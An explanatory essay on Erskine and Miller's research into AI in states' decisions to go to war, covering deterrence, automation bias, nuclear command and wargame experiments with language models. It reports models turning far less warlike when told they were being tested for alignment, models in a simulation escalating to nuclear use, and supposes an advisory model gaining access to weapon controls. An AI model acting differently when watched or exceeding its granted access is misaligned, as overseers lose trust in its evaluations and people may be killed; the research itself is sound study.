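# Erskine and Miller's four complications of AI in decisions to go to war

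## What Erskine and Miller argue, and why they expect AI to influence decisions on war

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and manage supplies. Toni Erskine and Steven E. Miller study the role AI may come to play in a state's decision whether to start a war, a subject that has drawn much less attention. They expect that role to grow, and they group the difficulties it would bring into four "complications". Erskine is Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University. Miller directs the International Security Program at Harvard University's Belfer Center and edits the journal *International Security*.

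The four complications come from Anticipating the Future of War, a research project that Erskine led from 2022 to 2025 on a grant from the Australian Department of Defence. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025) describes two workshops that she and Miller convened in Canberra, in June 2023 and July 2024, and a day in July 2024 when the researchers presented their first recommendations to Australian officials from defence, foreign affairs, industry and home affairs. The first workshop led to a special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, with twelve articles and an introduction, *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller 2024). Erskine's policy report followed in August 2025. A second special issue appeared in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* in January 2026. Its introduction, *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine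 and Miller 2026), presents thirteen more articles and restates the four complications at greater length. The contributors come from fields including law, physics and sociology. They do not all agree, and some think that a particular complication is overstated.

### From the battlefield to the "war-room"

Most research and diplomacy on military AI concerns its use in fighting, such as weapons that choose their own targets or software that recommends targets to a commander. Erskine and Miller focus on a government's earlier decision to begin a war or military intervention, which they call the resort to force. They describe this as a shift "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". The relevant law and ethics also shift, from *jus in bello*, which governs conduct once a war has begun, to *jus ad bellum*, which concerns when a state may go to war. The United Nations (UN) Charter forbids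 force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

Erskine and Miller consider only existing technology, and they see two ways it could affect the resort to force. One is automated self-defence, in which a state lets a system choose and carry out a response to an apparent attack without human intervention. One of their examples is a cyber attack. Suppose that software detects an intrusion, traces it to a foreign state and strikes back at that state's networks before any official has read the alert. If the counter-strike is grave enough, the state has resorted to force without anyone choosing to do so at the time.

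The other way AI could influence decisions on war is through decision-support systems, which give predictions or recommendations to the people who still make the decision. A system might estimate how likely a neighbour is to invade next month. Erskine and Miller point to reports that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, has already tested machine learning for anticipating an adversary's aggression.

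The boundary between the routes can move because, as Erskine and Miller note, a military command system that includes advisory software already has much of the technical groundwork for an automatic response. AI also already influences decisions indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse the material that eventually reaches leaders.

The four complications apply to both routes. In the authors' order they are:

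1. **Displaced human judgement.** Machines do not deliberate or hold back as people do, which could weaken deterrence (preventing an attack by making its expected costs exceed its gains) and escalate a conflict that no leader meant to escalate.
2. **Automation bias.** People tend to accept computer-generated outputs without adequate checking, and may lose their own skill and judgement by relying on them.
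3. **Opacity.** If nobody can explain how a system reached its output, a government may struggle to justify a war to its citizens and to other states; in 2026 the authors added the problem of holding anyone accountable.
4. **Disrupted organisations.** AI systems may change how a state's institutions deliberate and how its chains of command work.

The fourth complication has softened over time. In 2024 Erskine and Miller wrote that AI would probably make the existing faults of organisations worse. The August 2025 report to the Australian government and the 2026 introduction both leave open whether AI would degrade or enhance organisations' decisions. So by "complication" Erskine and Miller mean a difficulty that deserves study, not a finding that harm will follow.

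### Is AI in the war-room inevitable?

Erskine and Miller argue that AI will inevitably have a direct influence on decisions to go to war, and that this will happen soon. They gave two reasons in 2024 and added a third in 2026.

Erskine and Miller begin with the spread of AI into other kinds of decisions. Employers use it in recruitment, hospitals in diagnosis, airlines in the cockpit, and courts to judge whether offenders are likely to reoffend. A government weighing war also has to assess threats, predict what an adversary will do and compare courses of action, so AI would seem useful to it too.

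But hiring decisions and hospital scans are numerous, and somebody usually learns later whether the prediction was right. War does not provide such cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal that Miller edits, that machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the value of two things prediction depends on, good data and clear judgement about which outcomes are worth having. War may not provide enough of either.

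Goldfarb and Lindsay applied this idea in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which sorted military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether someone can define the goal precisely in advance. They expect automation to work in logistics, which meets both conditions, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, which meet neither. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines do best together. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine will then carry out its instructions using bad predictions, for instance by firing on the wrong target.

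This counts more against automated self-defence than against decision support. Automated self-defence is close to the dangerous combination, because "repel an attack" is a clear enough instruction but a system has few real attacks of the relevant kind to learn from. Decision support is more like intelligence and planning, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to help.

Their argument also predates ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of general text. Such a model needs no archive of past wars to summarise a thousand intercepted messages or draft a list of options. The shortage of data matters again when someone asks it whether an adversary will attack, because there are few past outcomes to check the answer against. Lindsay (2023) writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI needs many opportunities for training, but "war is a rare and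 unpredictable event". *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, still lists scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles to forecasting geopolitical events. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, but he would not rely on it for judgement or expect it to end strategic surprise.

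Wars are rare, so AI systems have little data to learn from, which is a reason to doubt that they will give good advice on whether to go to war. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that states will try them, because governments have acted on poor advice before.

The second premise is competition. If an adversary gains an advantage from AI, a state will feel that it has to match it, which Erskine and Miller deliberately call a *perceived* need. This pressure is clear where seconds matter, as in defence against missiles or cyber attacks. It is less clear for a government considering a war of choice, which can usually take another week to deliberate. A rival also cannot easily find out what software a cabinet consults, although that secrecy might increase suspicion as readily as reduce it.

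States can also refuse some uses of AI. Erskine and Miller say that governments have rejected fully automated nuclear launch, even though it might in principle strengthen deterrence, and have pledged to keep humans in charge of that decision. Since competition did not force them to adopt this use, it will not necessarily force them to adopt every other use. But the refusal is narrow, because leaders can still take as much advice from AI as they like.

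In 2026 Erskine and Miller added a premise about the companies that sell the technology. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI models for US defence and national security through partner firms, and in February 2025 Google dropped its published commitment not to design AI for weapons. Some of the announcements included promises of help with strategic planning and officials' decisions. Erskine and Miller conclude that algorithmic advice on whether to wage war has become part of the industry's business model.

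Anthropic's experience in early 2026 only partly supports the argument from business interests. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that the company wanted explicit guarantees that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but US forces used it in the attack on Iran hours later. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that Claude was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it with a more compliant rival would take months. A supplier can therefore insist on limits at a commercial cost, which the argument does not predict, but the customer kept using the product while it looked for another seller. Neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned advice on starting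 a war.

Together, the three premises make it likely, but not inevitable, that leaders will consult AI, directly or through their staff, when they next consider war. The premises give much weaker support for expecting automated self-defence than for expecting AI decision support. Erskine and Miller partly concede the point when they call their own proposal speculative elsewhere in the 2026 introduction.

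### The evidence from the war against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the obvious case to examine for AI's influence on a decision to go to war. AI certainly had a large role in the fighting. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and picks out possible targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. They add that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development.

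All of that concerns how the war is fought. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. That question is much closer to the one a leader faces before a war.

The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, described a use of AI closer to the decision to strike. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, it reported that Claude was used for intelligence assessments, including target identification and simulated battle scenarios, in the lead-up to the strikes. Such work could inform a president's decision as well as military planning, and it is unclear which it informed here. According to CBS News, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model as of March.

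Accounts of Trump's decision to go to war with Iran focus on the people involved. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026), a reconstruction from press reports, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February and argued that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. John Ratcliffe, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reportedly called the prospect of regime change farcical. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, laid out the operational risks without recommending for or against an attack, and Vice President JD Vance voiced scepticism. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA had judged a few weeks earlier that hardliners might replace Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, if he were gone. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national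 intelligence, gave Trump a similar warning before he went to war and added that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026).

Just Security's account does not mention AI, but the briefings remain secret, and analysts may have used AI to prepare them without any reporter learning of it. These reports describe AI's use in planning and fighting the war, but don't show what part, if any, it played in the decision to start it. They do suggest one limit on its influence, since a president who overrode his own intelligence chiefs could override a machine just as easily, or cite it only when its output supported him.

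### The regulatory blind spot

Governments have been negotiating about military AI for years, but Erskine and Miller complain that the talks almost never cover its use in decisions to go to war. They offer several reasons. Negotiators associate harm with weapons, so software that advises a cabinet seems far removed from killing. The same models also have harmless civilian uses. Deliberations about war are secret, and states dislike any restriction on their freedom to go to war.

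Their main example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led text that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 and nearly 60 had endorsed by October 2024. They read the Declaration as treating military AI purely as weaponry. That reading looks too narrow, because a provision quoted by Kahn and colleagues says states should train the people who use or approve "military AI capabilities" to reduce the risk of automation bias. This wording would cover software used by advisers as well as software in missiles. In 2024 Erskine and Miller themselves singled out the Declaration's call for a responsible human chain of command as relevant to their subject. Their criticism of its legal scope is stronger. They say the Declaration ties legal review to international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, and leaves out the UN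 Charter's rules on whether states may go to war.

Diplomats have since come closer to addressing the subject. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action that lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and that mentions the UN Charter. That December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, asking the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Erskine submitted *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* in response, and the Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarised its recommendations. Neither the Blueprint nor the collection of views is binding.

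The war has since brought the issue to the Security Council, where in November 2026 Iran's ambassador to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression, O'Connor reports. Aggression is a *jus ad bellum* charge, but the controversy behind it was over AI in the bombing campaign. The blind spot that Erskine and Miller describe is a lack of rules made for AI, although the Charter's prohibition on force binds a government whatever software advised it.

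### Loss of control, which the authors set aside

Erskine and Miller deliberately leave out AI that surpasses human abilities and escapes human control. They regard it as hypothetical and worry that a preoccupation with it hides existing dangers. They fear instead that leaders will cede responsibility to systems that merely appear to reason as people do. Nuclear weapons are the one area where they think present AI could contribute to a threat to human existence.

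This choice keeps their work close to what governments can buy today, but it leaves out systems that gain access nobody meant them to have. Erskine and Miller describe OpenAI's 2024 partnership with the defence company Anduril as intended to bring OpenAI's models into air defence and command systems. Suppose a model installed in such a system only to give advice gained access to a weapon's controls and fired at another state's aircraft. This would fit neither of Erskine and Miller's routes, because in one the state deliberately hands over the decision and in the other it keeps the decision for itself.

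## The first complication: displaced human judgement, deterrence and escalation

Erskine and Miller's first complication arises when a machine takes over part of a decision to go to war. A government that wants to know whether a rival will attack normally assumes that people will make the decision, and that they will deliberate, fear what a war might do to them, and usually recognise an attempt to calm the situation. If a machine makes part of the decision, the rival may not behave as this assumption predicts. Erskine and Miller therefore expect deterrence to become less reliable and some conflicts to escalate without anyone choosing to escalate them.

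Speed adds to the danger. Leaders in a crisis often have to tell an adversary that they will fight if pushed but are holding their fire for now. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects such messages to get lost when machines determine how fast a crisis moves, even if there is clear evidence of the adversary's intentions.

Automating retaliation could strengthen deterrence. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, firing back gains it nothing, so an attacker might hope that its surviving leaders would hold back. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that hope. Johnson takes this argument from Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped the theory of deterrence. The Soviet Union built a system for automated retaliation, Perimetr, which Western analysts call the Dead Hand. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz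 and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automation backs them.

But deterrence works only if the adversary also expects to be safe if it does not attack. A machine that might fire by mistake weakens that expectation and, in a crisis, gives the adversary a reason to disable it first. Automation could therefore make both retaliation more certain and war more likely. The first complication is more convincing as a warning about accidents than as a claim that machines make threats less credible.

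### Two fleets and a warning shot

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who wrote for both special issues, describes how such an accident might happen. In her scenario, two states each deploy armed autonomous underwater vehicles. State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside A's territorial waters, move closer, and use active sonar to gather information. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. State A has trained its vehicles to treat jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near the source, so they fire. A human captain would probably understand a near miss as a demand to stop. But State B's vehicles follow a simpler rule of defending themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, and they sink State A's vehicles with missiles.

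Both states had tested their vehicles, but neither had planned for meeting another unmanned fleet. Each rule is fairly ordinary on its own, since navies do fire warning shots and crews may defend themselves. The problem is combining them with nobody present to ask what the other side meant. Nobody has died yet, and the two governments can treat the loss as an accident if they want to. The scenario shows how machines could start an exchange of fire, but a war would need further decisions by people or other machines.

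Deeks's other two scenarios are bloodier. In one, a flawed system mistakes two foreign warships sailing peacefully through State A's waters for an imminent attack and sinks them. In the other, State B secretly corrupts the data State A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and registered in a third country for a warship about to attack, and fire on both the ship and a naval centre on that country's territory.

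The law on such mistakes is unsettled. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but it does not specify how careful a state must be before concluding that one has occurred. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking aircraft, and the US government suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a factual mistake. Several other governments seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively adopts a similar test, summarised in Erskine's policy report, under which the state has probably broken the law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or some recognised excuse applies. Some lawyers hold more strictly that whether a state has violated the prohibition on force depends on what its forces did, however careful it had been.

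A state has to take most of its care with an autonomous system before anything happens. A reasonable state would use good training data, test the system in realistic conditions and protect it against hacking. Deeks would also have the state try to hack its own system and test it against a hostile one. Under her standard, the owner of the flawed system might escape responsibility if it could prove that its testing was thorough. In the poisoning case, much depends on whether State B corrupted the data before State A ran its tests, because the tests should then have revealed the problem. The owners of the competing fleets probably both fail the standard, because so many navies now use underwater drones that an encounter is easy to foresee.

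A good legal defence might not prevent retaliation. Deeks thinks adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and in Erskine's report she advises governments not to replace people with systems that are no more accurate. After the poisoning, State A would have to contact the third country at once and perhaps share forensic evidence from the vehicles, which would show a country it had just attacked how its secret weapons work.

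### From automatic weapons to advice

In their 2026 introduction, Erskine and Miller extend the first complication to decision-support systems. They argue that such a system can displace human judgement even when people make the final decision, either because they accept its output without question or because events move too fast for them to examine it.

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) sketch what such a system might look like. Some of its models monitor sensor data for departures from peacetime patterns, such as missile launches or unusual traffic on supply routes. Others search intelligence reports, news and intercepted messages for anything out of the ordinary. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to further models that recommend strategies. The strategy models were trained partly on data collected and labelled for civilian purposes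 in peacetime.

An error in the first stage would therefore reach the leader twice, first as a threat and then as a plan based on that threat. The leader could easily mistake the plan for independent confirmation of the threat. Assaad and Williams know of no system like this in use for decisions on war, apart from the indirect use of AI in intelligence. They worry less about a machine telling a leader to declare war than about small influences that nobody can trace afterwards.

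This extension broadens the complication but makes it less specific to AI. Leaders have always relied on information that others selected, and staff officers and spies also make mistakes. AI would add speed, as well as errors that a rival government used to guessing at human motives would find hard to anticipate.

### Nuclear weapons

Erskine and Miller discuss nuclear weapons separately and distinguish three ways AI could affect a decision to use them. A state could let AI make the decision, leaders could rely on AI for information and advice, or AI could change the balance between nuclear forces and so change what leaders think they can risk.

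Governments have largely rejected letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar pledge that year at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

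Erskine and Miller welcome the pledges but do not think that a human in the loop is enough. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, perhaps based on AI outputs that he can neither understand nor check. Rival agencies may also send him conflicting outputs. He could end up only endorsing a conclusion that a machine had in effect already reached. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the consensus on human control as nonbinding and raises a related worry that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information before them.

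The case of Stanislav Petrov, which Assaad and Williams use in building their example, shows that a person in the loop needs a reason to doubt the machine that comes from somewhere else. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen. The American pledge covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out his orders, but having a person at each stage doesn't guarantee that anyone has such a reason.

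According to Erskine, Benjamin Zala, a contributor to the 2024 special issue, recommends that governments limit their use of AI-assisted warnings to tasks such as calculating how forces could evade an incoming attack. A state that moves its missile launchers in response to a false warning loses very little, but it cannot recall missiles it has fired. Zala is mostly critical of AI in nuclear command, and he points out that deterrence was already becoming more fragile because non-nuclear weapons, such as precision missiles and anti-satellite systems, can threaten nuclear forces.

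AI might make nuclear forces even more vulnerable. Erskine and Miller mention constant surveillance that finds mobile missile launchers, better sensors for tracking submarines, and cyber attacks that stop missiles before launch. They do not expect any of this to make a disarming strike possible soon. The more immediate danger is that a government will doubt whether its weapons would survive an attack and feel pressure to use them early.

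Yet Zala also thinks that machine learning, which is good at spotting anomalies, could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive. Horowitz (2026) argues that states which trust their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. If both are right, a state that used AI to protect its submarines would have less reason to automate their launch orders. But sensors that helped a state find its rival's submarines would give the rival more reason to automate its own.

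Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that nuclear states can be relied on to reason alike. Much deterrence theory assumes that the prospect of mutual destruction makes every government cautious. Zatsepina argues that AI adds speed, opacity and bias to the decision, and that its effects will depend on what each state already believes about deterrence. Russia is her main example. In Erskine's report she also predicts an arms race in AI for nuclear command, which would make each side's decisions harder for the other to anticipate.

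### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers first explored these dangers through wargames. Assaad and Williams describe one on deterrence, which Wong and colleagues published at the RAND Corporation in 2020. They report that AI systems were poor at understanding the signals people use to deter one another, and that escalation became more likely. This result is very close to what Erskine and Miller fear, but the game predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the systems that governments can buy now.

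In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a leader deciding on a military intervention in five scenarios, including an attack on a self-governing island. Chupilkin varied seven facts, such as the chance of a quick victory and the expected civilian deaths, which gave 128 combinations for each scenario. The model rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100 and answered each version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers. The average rating was about 35. Strong domestic support raised it by 26 points and a high probability of victory raised it by 23, while heavy civilian casualties lowered it by only 6.

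Four other models then answered one of the scenarios. Their averages ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of supplier could matter considerably.

The wording of the question matters too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, put a simpler version to 20 newer models and collected 12,800 answers. Average willingness to start a war was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when an added sentence told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model became less willing. The chance of success was originally the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties became the most important for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. Chupilkin does not conclude that any model was being deceptive. But a defence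 ministry that announced its tests in this way could approve an adviser that is more warlike in use than it was in testing.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, studied nuclear policy. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They ran every prompt five times and gathered about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

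Payne's simulation was far more violent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it, without knowing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

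Some of Payne's results concern unintended escalation. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one and told only that model that it was an accident. This happened twice when GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme move, and both times the result was all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's opponents also misjudged its restraint. They came to expect caution because it was usually cautious in games without a deadline, but it escalated sharply when it faced defeat at a deadline.

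GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model cannot explain why it used nuclear weapons so much more often in Payne's. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many turns on which to use nuclear weapons, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The tasks also differed, because Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent and had little to gain by holding back when they were about to lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues only asked for a recommendation.

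The experiments measured how models behave and did not test whether a president would follow their advice, so they do not show directly what a real leader would do. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions, so their figures cannot show that models are more warlike than people. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but those models are now long out of date. Unreliability is the better-supported worry. Advice that changes when someone asks again or adds a sentence is a poor basis for a decision on war, and a rival has an even harder task predicting what the advised government will do.

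### Could AI make leaders more careful?

Human judgement also has a poor record. People shot down the airliner in 1988, and people decided to attack Iran in 2026 despite warnings from intelligence chiefs. Johnson describes two biases that make leaders underestimate the risk of accidents. They overrate their control over events, and they imagine that the adversary's government is more unified and disciplined than it is. So displacing human judgement is a loss only where it would have been better than the machine's.

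Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, writing in the 2024 special issue, think AI could improve what they call security dilemma sensibility, which is a leader's openness to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions may have caused that fear. According to Erskine, they suggest that AI could find signs of such fear in historical and current data that analysts would miss. They develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack.

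Wheeler and Holmes want AI to assist leaders, not replace direct contact between them, because they think trust often comes from meeting face to face. Their proposal also faces a difficulty, because a system that looked only at military movements could easily confuse a state that fears an attack with one that is planning an attack. Both may put aircraft on alert and disperse their forces. Much of what Western governments learned about Soviet fears in 1983 came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. An AI system could have helped NATO's leaders see those fears only if it had access to information like his.

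## The second complication: automation bias and the loss of human skill

AI advice of the kind Wheeler and Holmes propose can help leaders only if the people receiving it can tell when it is bad. Erskine and Miller's second complication is that leaders and their staff may stop checking the advice, and may eventually lose the ability to check it.

Automation bias is the failure to check a computer's output. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, such as a false report of an attack, or to miss a real attack because the computer raised no alarm. Deskilling happens more slowly: an analyst who has left threat estimates to software for ten years may no longer be able to write one, or to recognise a bad one. Erskine and Miller include what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral judgement because they no longer exercise it. Leaders may also treat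 the machine as responsible for their own decisions, even when its advice is good and their skills are intact.

Presidents and prime ministers seldom decide whether to start a war, so relying on AI would deprive them of little practice. Deskilling seems more likely among the analysts and staff officers who assess threats and draft options every day.

Relying on a machine is justified, not biased, when the trust matches the machine's record on the task. Too little trust can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is more reliable than human judgment.

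### What an alarm is worth

How far to trust a warning depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how good the system is. An example with invented numbers, which is not Erskine and Miller's, shows how much rarity matters. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 periods. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the periods without an attack.

In a million periods there will be 100 attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. It will also raise 9,999 false alarms during the 999,900 quiet periods. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack. A leader who had heard only that the system was "99% accurate" could easily assume an alarm meant a 99% chance of attack.

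If each period is a day, a real attack happens about once every 27 years and a false alarm about every 100 days. A government that accepted every alarm and struck back would probably attack an innocent country within months.

Ignoring the alarms would also be a mistake. Each one raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which is enough reason to wake people up and look for other evidence. If a second system with the same error rates also reported an attack, and its errors were unrelated to the first system's, the chance would rise to about 50%. But two systems trained on the same data would probably make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would then add little evidence.

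### Erskine's two risks

Erskine argues that relying on decision-support systems could weaken the international norms that restrain states from going to war. She distinguishes two ways this could happen.

She calls one "misplaced responsibility", the comforting illusion that an AI system can be responsible for a decision in a person's place. Erskine and Miller suspect that the illusion may sometimes be wishful, because it lets leaders "off the moral hook". A prime minister who would hesitate to order an invasion might find it easier if the order seemed only to carry out a system's recommendation, because the prime minister would feel less responsible for the war, even though the case for it was no stronger.

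The other risk is "predicted permissibility". Whether a state may go to war depends on difficult judgements, such as whether an attack is imminent and whether any alternative to force remains. Advisers often disagree about them. Erskine fears that a system will replace this disagreement with a single answer and more certainty than the evidence supports. Suppose it puts the chance that a neighbour will invade within a month at 85%. That estimate could easily end the discussion, even though it doesn't show whether the neighbour is reacting to the state's own mobilisation or whether an offer of talks would change its plans.

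False certainty does not always favour war, however, since a system could also be wrongly certain that the neighbour will not attack. Erskine's conclusion holds only if errors matter more in one direction. One reason they would is that the law forbids force by default. A false warning seems to give a government the exception it needs, while a false reassurance leaves the prohibition in place, though it may leave the state badly exposed. Another reason is that leaders who already want a war can cite only the outputs that support it.

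Erskine's remedies mostly concern how leaders see AI systems. She would teach leaders how the systems work and what they cannot do, and have governments state explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders. She wants designers to avoid making the systems seem human and to build in reminders of their limits. She also wants new international norms on whether, when and how states may use AI in judgements about starting a war.

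Reminders may be the least effective of these. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A system that prompted an adviser for her own estimate before showing its own might therefore work better than one with a warning on every page.

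### How cadets and officers treat a machine's advice

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public had all attended university and were 25 or younger.

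Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. These variations make eight conditions, and in a ninth the participants received no advice. Everyone played ten rounds.

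In the summary tables, cadets changed their answer after advice in 14% of tasks and the public in 23%. Kahn and colleagues give lower rates elsewhere, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets were also more discriminating, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the public's rate barely changed. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to either group.

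Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When they counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

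The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the public's deference may have been sensible. The groups still differed in deference after an adjustment for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

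Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The figure probably exaggerates aversion because it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The number of trials Kahn and colleagues counted is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. They also acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

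West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain why they did better. The experiment can't establish that, because the cadets were volunteers and took part three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used AI.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are much closer than cadets to the role of advising presidents. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his own summary of the survey, he received nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new military AI technology, for a total of more than 800 ratings. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed.

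Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than when there were two or fewer. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Officers' trust in AI was 0.07 higher for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

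Their trust did not depend on which other countries had adopted the technology, even when these were China or Russia. Competition may still lead governments to buy systems that their officers distrust.

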